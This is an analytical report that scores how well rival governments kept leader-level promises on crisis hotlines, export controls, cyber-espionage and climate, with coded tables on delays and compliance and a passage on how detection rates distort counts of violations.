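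Chinese leaders suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation, according to Fortune. China's political system also relies on slow consultation, which leaves generals little freedom to speak for themselves. Both explanations fit the record. China answered when Milley offered reassurance and when an American admiral called in 2008 about earthquake relief, but declined calls after incidents it blamed on the United States.

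The type of channel may matter too. A phone call fails if a senior official refuses to answer, but a written notification arrives even if nobody wants to talk. The Soviet and Russian links with the best records mainly carried text, while the lines that China left unanswered were for conversations. Because China has no comparable text link with the United States, this evidence can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the government.

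### Talks that leaders start or restart

In June 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin agreed in Geneva to begin talks on strategic stability, meaning how to reduce the risk of nuclear war. (They also agreed to talks on ransomware.) Deputy foreign ministers first met six weeks later, set up two working groups at their second meeting in September, and met again in January 2022. The United States ended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. The promise of stability talks passes the follow-up test, though the talks lasted about seven months and produced no agreement.

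China has also stopped talks to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore them at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, where they also discussed AI. The two countries' most senior military officers spoke by video on 21 December, but a promised call between regional commanders did not take place until September 2024. The Watch, an American military magazine, lists that call and several later meetings, but says they did not provide a reliable way to communicate in a crisis.

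The two militaries are still working on one through the crisis-communication memorandum they promised in September 2026. Officials met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations. It is too early to score this promise.

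### How long the channels took

Delays in the table run from the first leader-level promise, or from the signature for the 1963 hotline. The last column gives scores at two and five years, for action on channels and rules and for follow-up on talks. At Geneva in 1985 the leaders promised only to explore the idea of Risk Reduction Centers, so the score for the centers is based on the 1987 agreement. Verification scores match action scores because both sides witness these acts. The list is a selection of the promises most like the AI incident channel and omits others, such as the hotlines between India and Pakistan.

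| Promise | Delay | Staff | Routine use | Use in a crisis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline (1963, near-class) | 2 months | Military operators and translators | Hourly tests | Yes, from 1967 | Y, Y |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | None | Naval officers and attachés | Annual meetings | Yes, in 1973 | Y?, Y? |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1985) | 28 months | US State Department; Soviet, then Russian, Defence Ministry | Tests every two hours | Yes, in 2001 | Y, Y |
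| US–China presidential line (1997) | 7 months | Leaders' staffs | Occasional calls; no known regular tests | Jiang took a week to talk in 1999 | Y, Y |
| Joint Data Exchange Center (1998) | Never opened | Officers from both sides (planned) | None | None | N, N |
| US–China defence line (2007) | 7 months | Defence ministries | Test calls and greetings | Refused in 2023 | Y, Y |
| US–Russian cyber line (2013) | Under 7 months | Risk Reduction Centers and security officials | Few messages | Yes, in 2016 | Y, Y |
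| US–Russian stability talks (2021) | 6 weeks | Deputy foreign ministers | Three meetings | Ended in 2022 | Y, Y |
| US–China military contacts (2023) | 5 weeks | Senior officers and officials | Calls and meetings | No known case | Y, E |

The median delay for the five channels that opened was about seven months. This excludes the Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules and relied on attachés already in place. Either leaving out the near-class hotline or counting the Data Exchange Center as an endless delay still gives a median of about seven months.

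## Pledges on exports of sensitive technology

Each side can test a hotline by sending a message. Export pledges are harder to check, because they concern what companies ship to their customers, often in a third country. In the cases below, governments kept all five promises to change a published export rule, but China probably kept only one of its four promises to stop supplying other countries. (Three of those four were much the same promise about missiles, repeated over nine years.)

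### How export controls work

A government publishes a list of sensitive goods and technology, and companies must apply for a licence to sell anything on it abroad. Officials look at who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the item, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (Gordon 2002) describes a typical system, in which the buyer must also guarantee to use the goods only as declared. Outsiders see little of this process because governments usually keep licence decisions confidential. Many listed items are also "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Even when a forbidden shipment is discovered, it may be unclear whether officials approved it, ignored it or never knew about it. A government can also break a promise to allow exports without making this obvious, by announcing that licences are available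 and then granting very few.

### China's missile pledges

The United States wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987. Countries that follow them restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of parts for those missiles.

In 1991 Washington imposed sanctions because Chinese suppliers had sent Pakistan parts for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. China tentatively promised in November 1991, and again in February 1992, to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines, and Washington lifted the sanctions. In 1993 Washington concluded that more M-11 parts had gone to Pakistan and imposed sanctions again, then lifted them after China reaffirmed its promise in a joint statement in October 1994. The transfers violated China's pledges but broke no treaty, because the guidelines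 are not a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Foreign ministers handled both pledges, so they are close to, but outside, the class of agreements made by leaders that this report examines.

China's next pledge was more specific. On 21 November 2000, its Foreign Ministry said that China would not help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and that it would publish a list of controlled items "at an early date". Less than an hour later, the State Department waived sanctions for past Chinese missile assistance to Pakistan and Iran and resumed reviewing American companies' applications to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, reports that Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin had approved the deal at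 a summit in Brunei. Their approval could justify including it in the main count, but neither leader signed or announced it, so the table lists it as a near-class case with a question mark.

Within a year, the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for sending missile parts to Pakistan. The Washington Times had reported 12 such shipments since the start of 2001. China's Foreign Ministry called the intelligence behind the report "fabricated out of thin air", according to Wagner's *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation*.

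China published the missile export rules in August 2002, 21 months after promising them. It released them just before a senior American official arrived in Beijing to help prepare a summit between Jiang and George W. Bush, and published rules on biological exports 11 days before the summit. The timing suggests that the summit served as a deadline, much as the change of date did for the temporary missile-warning centre in Colorado.

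Establishing what China had exported took much longer. The Clinton administration needed eight years to determine that Pakistan had received complete M-11 missiles, not just parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. The administration probably delayed partly because a formal finding would have triggered sanctions it did not want.

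Nearly all the public evidence against China comes from American agencies, and the mistaken suspicions about Soviet nuclear tests are a reason to treat it with caution. But the accusations against China continued under several administrations, including one that was trying to avoid sanctions. The table therefore lists the pledges as broken, with question marks for 1994 and 2000.

The Chinese government no longer transfers complete missile systems, according to official American reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). But Chinese companies still sell parts and materials, and in April 2026 the State Department said that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment. Whether such sales break the 2000 pledge depends on how far a government is responsible for companies it could stop. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department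 official, argued that after 20 years, weak enforcement becomes a choice by the government.

### The 1997 bargain over Iran

Clinton and Jiang made a broader bargain in Washington on 29 October 1997. China promised not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It could finish two existing projects, a very small research reactor and a plant to make metal cladding for nuclear fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*. In return, Clinton agreed to open American nuclear trade with China under a 1985 agreement that the two countries had never implemented. China also promised to strengthen its controls on dual-use nuclear goods by mid-1998.

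The leaders' public text, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint United States-China Statement* (1997), does not name Iran. White House officials told reporters that China had given its assurance confidentially in writing because it was reluctant to name third countries on paper, according to the Office of the Press Secretary's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997). The document was a letter from Vice Premier Qian Qichen to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East and West Still Divided Despite Summit*. Members of Congress could read the letter, so the pledge was more than a one-sided American claim. It is a near-class case because neither president is known to have signed the letter. A coder could reasonably include it, however, since Clinton had insisted on the pledge and the final exchange took place on the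 day of the summit.

China seems to have kept the promise at first. American intelligence agencies reported that the pledge appeared to be holding, but dropped that judgement in a report published in February 2001. Two years later the CIA's director warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from it. Still, China does not appear to have sold Iran the uranium conversion plant that had most worried Washington, though Iran later built one itself using Chinese designs. The pledge therefore counts as kept at two years and as kept, but disputed, at five.

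The other two promises are easier to judge. China issued its dual-use nuclear regulations on 17 June 1998, on time. Clinton signed the required certifications in January 1998, and the congressional review ended in March, less than five months after the summit. American companies could then apply to sell nuclear equipment to China. But Westinghouse did not sell its four reactors there until 2007, in a deal announced at $8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

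Clinton told Congress that the United States and China had agreed on exchanges of information and visits so that the United States could confirm that China used American equipment peacefully (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). No similar arrangement covered China's dealings with Iran, which American intelligence had to monitor alone.

China probably kept its Iran pledge better than its missile pledges partly because the United States could punish a violation by ending nuclear trade. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States could also punish missile violations by stopping satellite launches. China's interests also differed. American officials thought China saw little benefit in helping Iran get nuclear weapons, while Pakistan was a close partner and a useful counterweight to India.

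### What Trump and Xi suspended

By autumn 2025 Washington and Beijing were restricting exports to each other. At the end of September, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by those companies (the Affiliates Rule). On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

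Both governments confirmed the one-year suspensions, as the sanctions research firm Kharon documented at the time. The White House also claimed, in a fact sheet reported in Fortune (2025), that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and end investigations of American chip companies. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* points out that this list was broader than China's account. The table therefore covers only the suspensions.

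The American suspension took effect on 10 November 2025 and lasted the full year. China suspended its October controls for the same period and also paused two older bans, one on sending dual-use goods to 16 American companies and organisations, and the other on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States. It kept a separate ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

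Goods may still not be delivered after China suspends an export control. Exporters still had to apply for a licence to supply the 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). American complaints about rare earths also continued, and in May 2026 the White House reported only a vague promise from China to address them. The count excludes that promise.

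Trump had said that the two countries would renegotiate the truce every year, according to Firstpost. When the first year ended, however, they extended it by only two months:

| Measure suspended in November 2025 | Extended until |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare earth controls | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | About 10 January 2027 |
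| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | 27 January 2027 |

The dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), Xinhua, and People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times called the extension on metals a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also lets both governments threaten to restore the controls again in January.

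### Chips that Washington approved and Beijing held back

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a powerful AI chip that the United States had previously kept from China. He said he had told Xi. Only the United States had to act to permit the sales, so the announcement satisfies the rule on which government must confirm a promise. A coder could still exclude it as a unilateral policy change.

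Seven months later, in July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The main obstacle now came from China rather than the United States. Beijing had been blocking imports, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported, and Chinese companies were increasingly buying chips made at home.

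Beijing then began approving imports case by case. By mid-August the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If those figures are right, each had received about a tenth of its allowance.

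Washington approved the sales, but large deliveries had not taken place by August. In 1998, the legal barrier to nuclear trade also fell within months, but the first big reactor contract took nine more years. Forecasting questions about export promises therefore need to specify whether they concern legal permission or actual trade.

### Reversal by decree

Both governments can start or stop these measures quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, filed its two-month extension on a Thursday afternoon, and it took effect the following Monday. American law allows such changes without advance notice or public comment, and Congress did not have to vote. China's commerce ministry only has to make an announcement. By contrast, a country that wants to restore missiles destroyed under a treaty has to rebuild them, which takes years and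 is hard to hide.

The suspensions under the truce expire in January 2027. The controls will then return automatically unless officials extend the suspensions again or replace them.

The truce also didn't stop either side from adding new restrictions. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. A month later, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted chip exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026, relaying CNN's reporting). According to Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026), the aim was to limit China's remote access to advanced computing. Neither step violated the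 suspensions agreed in 2025, which covered only particular rules, so both governments could keep their promises while making AI technology harder to trade.

Both sides may also have kept the truce partly because each could quickly reverse its concessions. If Washington had restored the Affiliates Rule early, Beijing would have known the same day and could have restored its rare earth controls within the week, so neither side could gain much by cheating. Pakistan's missile suppliers faced a much smaller risk of retaliation, because proving a violation could take years.

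### Coded export promises

All the promises below are statements of intent except the 1994 joint statement, which the foreign ministers signed. None was a promise to hold talks, so the follow-up test does not apply. Each promise is again scored two and five years after it was made. A published rule passes the verification test because both governments can read it. The 2025 suspensions already have both scores because each covered a single year that has now ended.

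Governments kept all four promises in the main count that are ready to score, but each promise required a government only to change its own rules. The four come from just two summits and provide little evidence of whether rivals would accept lasting limits on what they sell.

| Promise | Count | Instrument | Action | Verification | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China follows missile export guidelines (1991–92) | Near-class | – | N, N | N, N | US sanctions in 1993 |
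| China reaffirms the guidelines (1994) | Near-class | – | N?, N? | N, N | Missile aid to Pakistan reportedly grew in 1999 |
| China ends new nuclear cooperation with Iran (1997) | Near-class? | – | Y, Y? | N, N | US doubts from 2001 |
| China tightens dual-use nuclear controls (1997) | Main | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Rules issued June 1998 |
| US opens nuclear trade with China (1997) | Main | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Reactor sale in 2007 |
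| China stops helping others build nuclear-capable missiles (2000) | Near-class? | – | N?, N? | N, N | Chinese firms still supply Iran |
| China publishes missile export controls (2000) | Near-class? | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Rules issued August 2002 |
| US suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year (2025) | Main | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Extended to January 2027 |
| China suspends new rare earth controls for a year (2025) | Main | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Extended to January 2027 |
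| US allows H200 sales to China (2025) | Main? | E, E | E, E | E, E | About 20,000 chips delivered by August 2026 |

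## Pledges on cyber operations

Promises about hacking are among the hardest to score, because a hacker who steals a design leaves the original where it was, and its owner may never notice. Missile smuggling is easier to detect, since the parts have to travel by ship or truck and someone may photograph them on the way. In the cases below, governments held the talks they had promised and opened a hotline, but China probably didn't keep its promise to stop stealing business secrets.

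### What Obama and Xi promised

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached their agreement in Washington on 25 September 2015. According to the White House fact sheet, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Obama said at the leaders' press conference that the United States did not engage in such theft, so by his account only China would have to change its behavior.

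Ordinary spying remained allowed. To prove a breach, an accuser has to show that a theft took place, that a government carried it out or knowingly supported it, and that the aim was commercial. The aim is especially hard to prove, because spying on defence firms is allowed and a stolen navigation system could end up in a warship, a fishing boat or both. The United States has itself hacked foreign companies, including Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, though it denies doing so for commercial advantage.

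The United States had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing business secrets, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers and on those who benefit from their thefts. By late August newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Xi arrived in Washington eight days later, and Obama never used the order against China.

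The two presidents also promised a dialogue between ministers, to be held by the end of 2015 and then twice a year, and a hotline for urgent cases. Ministers met on 1 December 2015 and agreed on guidelines for requesting help with investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They met twice more in 2016. The presidents had also promised a group of senior experts to discuss norms of state behaviour, and it had met by June 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016).

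The hotline was working by December 2016, at most 14 months after the summit, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The median delay remains about seven months when the hotline is added to the five channels examined earlier, which include the US–Russian cyber line of 2013.

The dialogue then slowed down. In December 2016 the ministers recommended meeting once a year. Donald Trump and Xi replaced the dialogue with a broader one in April 2017, and the new dialogue met that October. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) records that officials there reaffirmed the 2015 pledge and hoped to meet again in 2018. No second meeting seems to have followed.

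The count leaves out one promise, that each government would give "timely responses" to the other's requests for help. The presidents set no time limit, and the ministers' reports on individual cases are not public.

### How FireEye counted intrusions

FireEye, an American security company, published the most influential evidence on Chinese conduct in *Redline Drawn* (June 2016). Its analysts reviewed 72 groups that they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. They identified 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The data came from FireEye's investigations of break-ins, the networks it monitored for clients, and its automated detection products. FireEye would therefore have missed most break-ins at companies that had never dealt with it.

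Breaches fell by 90% in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). After the agreement there were about ten breaches a month, and the number kept falling, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016). Softpedia credited the agreement for the decline, but FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met.

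FireEye's total also includes break-ins that the presidents had not banned. It covers government agencies as well as companies, whatever the hackers wanted, so it includes a good deal of permitted spying. Some of the break-ins may also not have led to theft, since hackers can enter a network without removing files. FireEye described ten sets of intrusions at companies after the agreement, and its analysts did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them. In several cases, though, the hackers had gathered files or stolen passwords, apparently to prepare for taking more.

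Another complication is that the monthly figures show "active" compromises, so an intrusion that lasted a year apparently counted in each of twelve months. If hackers break into five networks a month and stay for a year, about 60 intrusions are active at once. If defenders learn to remove them within two months, the number drops to about ten, even though hackers are breaking in as often as before. Some of the fall that FireEye measured could therefore reflect faster removal, but how much is unclear because FireEye did not publish the length of each intrusion.

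Still, the fall was probably real. In July 2018 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, an American government agency with access to classified intelligence, reported that Chinese activity was continuing at lower volumes than before the agreement. Its report, *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), also noted that most detected operations against private industry were aimed at defence contractors or at IT and communications firms. Many of those could be legitimate targets under the 2015 terms. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* criticised a Defense News story for presenting the report as a warning that Chinese commercial theft was still growing.

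### American findings of violation

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was continuing a long-standing policy of hacking American firms for their commercial secrets. The finding supported new tariffs, but the evidence for it was limited. Most of the thefts it described took place before the agreement, according to the first part of *Careful what you wish for* (2018), published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

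A criminal case that prosecutors unsealed in November 2017 is more specific. Staff of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, allegedly hacked Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, an American maker of positioning equipment. Prosecutors said the technology allegedly taken from Trimble in early 2016 had no military applications. The alleged theft comes close to the conduct the presidents had banned, but it is unclear whether the Chinese government knew about it. The second part of The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) reports that Boyusec seems to have worked as a contractor for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Even so, it found only limited evidence of clear violations since 2015.

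The formal accusation came in December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two members of a group known as APT10. The group had allegedly broken into companies that run computer systems for other businesses and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries, in industries such as mining, banking and medical equipment. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the alleged activity violated China's 2015 commitment. In *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the UK government also attributed the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security and accused China of breaking a similar promise to the UK. Neither defendant has stood trial.

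American officials have not softened their view since then. In May 2024, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) wrote that China had become more aggressive, particularly through cyber intrusions.

These findings depend partly on what officials wanted to publicise. In 2016 the Obama administration had a diplomatic success to protect, and in 2018 the Trump administration was making a case for tariffs. The British finding matters because Britain was not imposing tariffs on China, though it shares much of its intelligence with the United States.

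### Why detected intrusions fell

The agreement can't have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, but it may have prolonged it. Indictments and the threat of sanctions fit the dates better. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), the decline began around the time of the May 2014 charges and was steepest in the summer of 2015, before the summit. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited the indictments and the embarrassment that followed a 2013 report exposing a Chinese military hacking unit. (Mandia had founded the firm that wrote the report, so he had a stake in that explanation.) FireEye also suggested that China might have arranged the last drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

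Some Chinese military hackers had been using government equipment after work to steal secrets for private profit, until Xi's anti-corruption campaign made this dangerous. Then, in December 2015, China moved most of its military hackers into a new force that concentrated on preparing for war. Adam Segal, an expert on Chinese cyber policy, gives both as reasons for the decline in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018). The anti-corruption campaign came early enough that it could explain the decline in 2014, but the new force came too late. The reorganisation helps to explain why theft continued, because the Ministry of State Security took over much of the work.

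The ministry's hackers were also better at hiding. In *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, Segal (2018) describes fewer, more targeted attacks and argues for measuring economic damage rather than the number of attacks. As soon as FireEye published its count, Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raised the possibility that hackers were concealing their attacks better. FireEye's evidence is mixed. One group switched to stealthier tools after a security report exposed its old ones in 2014, while another used the same tools for two years. But analysts can only describe the groups they can still detect, so this evidence is biased towards careless groups.

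The most likely account is that American pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the number of intrusions, the agreement helped to keep it low for a while, and concealment made the fall look larger than it was. The score for action at two years depends on how much weight each explanation gets:

| Main cause of the fall | Action at two years | Action at five years |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Y? | N |
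| Indictments and the threat of sanctions | Y? | N |
| Military reorganisation | N | N |
| Better concealment | N | N |

If Xi ordered the thefts to stop, a coder could treat the few known cases before September 2017 as lapses by contractors. The score would be the same whether he did so because of the agreement or because he feared sanctions. If the work moved from soldiers to intelligence officers, or became harder to see, the government was still doing what it had promised not to do. The five-year score is "no" in every row because of the APT10 campaign.

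The final table lists the pledge as a disputed "no" at two years, mainly because of the Trimble case and APT10's operations in 2017. A large reduction in theft would receive half credit on the Toronto researchers' scale, but it does not pass the action test. Unlike the negotiators of the 1974 test ban, Obama and Xi did not agree to overlook occasional breaches.

Verification is also coded "no." In their dialogue, the ministers had agreed to review how well each side answered requests for help, which falls far short of checking whether a government had stopped stealing. A coder could still defend a "yes" at two years, because Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson, in *Joint Statement*, presented the dialogue as a way of ensuring that both sides kept their commitments.

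### When better detection hides better conduct

The difficulty applies to any promise not to do something secret. What outsiders count is

detected violations = actual violations × share detected.

Suppose hackers commit 200 thefts in a year and defenders detect 20% of them, or 40. The two governments then sign an agreement, and thefts fall to 100 a year. Over the same period, companies buy better security software, and the share detected doubles to 40%. Defenders again detect 40 thefts, so the agreement appears to have done nothing, even though thefts fell by half after it was signed.

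The count can also overstate a decline. If hackers still commit 200 thefts but hide them so well that defenders detect only 2%, the count drops from 40 to 4. That is a 90% fall, the same as the one reported in 2016, even though the number of thefts has not changed. For concealment alone to explain the reported fall, the share detected would have to drop by nine-tenths, which seems unlikely in two years. If that share only halved, actual intrusions would still have fallen by 80%.

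Two independent detectors can help estimate the total number of thefts. If one company finds 40 thefts, another finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists, the first company has found a fifth of the second's cases. If it has also found a fifth of all cases, the total is about 200. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works less well for hackers, because a group that evades one company's software will probably evade the other's too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Security companies also rarely share their full lists.

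Forecasters should therefore be careful with questions that depend on reported violations. A rise in reports after an agreement could mean that one side is cheating more, that investigators have improved, or that officials have become more willing to accuse the other side publicly.

### The G20 repeats the pledge

At their November 2015 summit in Antalya, Turkey, the G20 leaders affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (ICT is information and communications technology). The wording, quoted in CSIS's *G20 Communiqué Agrees on Language to Not Conduct Cyber Economic Espionage*, closely follows the Obama–Xi text but omits "knowingly". In *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015), the White House presented the pledge as building on the Obama–Xi agreement.

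The leaders agreed on what countries should do, which is slightly weaker than promising what their own governments would do. The count still includes the pledge, with a question mark, and gives it the same scores for action as the Obama–Xi pledge. Britain judged the APT10 campaign inconsistent with this pledge, and American counterintelligence officials reported in 2018 that Russian hackers had taken intellectual property from American energy, healthcare and technology companies. A later briefing for G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations’ prosperity*, concluded that the threat was more significant than ever.

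This case adds little new information because much of the evidence concerns the same Chinese conduct. Treating the two pledges as independent failures would count APT10's conduct twice.

### Ransomware and the REvil arrests

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 a Russian-speaking criminal group used it against Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast, and the company shut down its pipeline for several days. Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 types of critical infrastructure that Biden said should be off limits. Biden told reporters that experts from both countries would discuss what was off limits and follow up on specific cases. Putin described a looser agreement to begin consultations on cybersecurity. Under the rule for accounts that differ, the two leaders promised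 only to talk.

Two weeks later another group, REvil, attacked as many as 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya. Biden called Putin and demanded action, and officials from the White House and the Kremlin began meeting regularly. In September Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director, said there was no indication that Russia had cracked down. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 alleged members of REvil at the United States' request. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

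The arrests went beyond what Putin had publicly promised, and they were easy to observe, unlike a decision to stop stealing secrets. But they came as Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, and many analysts suspected that Russia wanted to show the United States what it stood to lose by imposing sanctions. Cooperation ended after the full-scale invasion that February. A Russian security official said in April that the United States had closed the channel.

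Without American evidence, the Russian cases shrank. Courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mainly on charges involving stolen payment data and malicious software. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025, but the court released them because they had already spent long enough in custody.

The talks pass the follow-up test because the two governments held them. Under Biden's version of the promise, the arrests would also count as action. Under either version, a coder cannot tell whether Russia reduced ransomware attacks, because the criminals were private groups that could change their names and many victims pay without telling anyone.

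### Coded cyber promises

All six promises below are statements of intent, scored in the same way as the earlier ones.

| Promise | Count | Follow-up | Instrument | Action | Verification | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China: no state theft of business secrets for commercial gain (2015) | Main | – | – | N?, N | N?, N | US alleged violations from 2018 |
| US and China: ministerial dialogue on cybercrime (2015) | Main | Y, Y? | – | – | Y, Y? | Three meetings; successor met in 2017 |
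| US and China: cybercrime hotline (2015) | Main | – | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Opened by December 2016 |
| US and China: experts' group on cyber norms (2015) | Main | Y, Y | – | – | Y, Y | First met by June 2016 |
| G20: no state theft of business secrets for commercial gain (2015) | Main? | – | – | N?, N | N, N | Britain alleged a breach in 2018 |
| US and Russia: talks on ransomware (2021) | Main | Y, Y | – | –? | Y, Y | REvil arrests in January 2022; talks ended after the invasion of Ukraine |

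## Climate and clean-technology pledges

Outsiders can track carbon emissions much more easily than hacking. A tonne of coal releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide (CO2), so analysts can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) does this for China using official and commercial data. Publishing such figures does little harm to national security, because an attacker learns much less from a power station's coal consumption than from a missile's location.

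These estimates have limits, since most depend on official statistics. In 2015 China raised its coal consumption figures for some earlier years by as much as 17%, so outside estimates based on the old figures were too low. Analysts also disagree about small changes in emissions. Myllyvirta finds that China's emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024, but the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* describes two years of slow growth before a projected fall of 0.9% in 2026.

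This report counts climate pledges because leaders of rival powers set public targets and promise to change the technologies their countries use for power, transport and cooling. Each side has less to fear from cheating than with a military agreement, because the United States does not become easier to attack if China burns more coal than it promised. But governments have a separate reason to fall short, since cutting emissions costs money at home while most of the benefit goes to other countries.

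### The G20 and fuel subsidies

In Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20's leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term". They did not define either expression. Several members, including Britain, then reported that they had no inefficient subsidies to remove.

The International Energy Agency measures consumer fuel subsidies as the gap between a fuel's local price and its world price, multiplied by the amount sold. On this measure, subsidies worldwide rose from about $300 billion in 2009 to nearly $500 billion in 2014, largely because oil became more expensive. If a government holds petrol at 50 cents a litre while the world price rises from 60 cents to a dollar, the measured subsidy per litre grows fivefold without any change in policy.

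Some members did act. India stopped controlling petrol prices in 2010 and diesel prices in October 2014. Barack Obama repeatedly asked Congress to repeal tax breaks for fossil fuel companies, but Congress kept them. Because the promise covered the whole group, it fails the action test at five years, though a coder could argue that "medium term" means longer than that. The Toronto researchers' average scores for climate promises are much more favourable: 74% for the G7 (*G7 performance on climate change*, G7 France: The Évian Summit, 2026) and 69% for the G20 (*Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021).

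### HFCs: nine years from statement to ratification

Refrigerators and air conditioners use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate far more per kilogram than CO2. HFC use grew as countries phased out ozone-depleting refrigerants under the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

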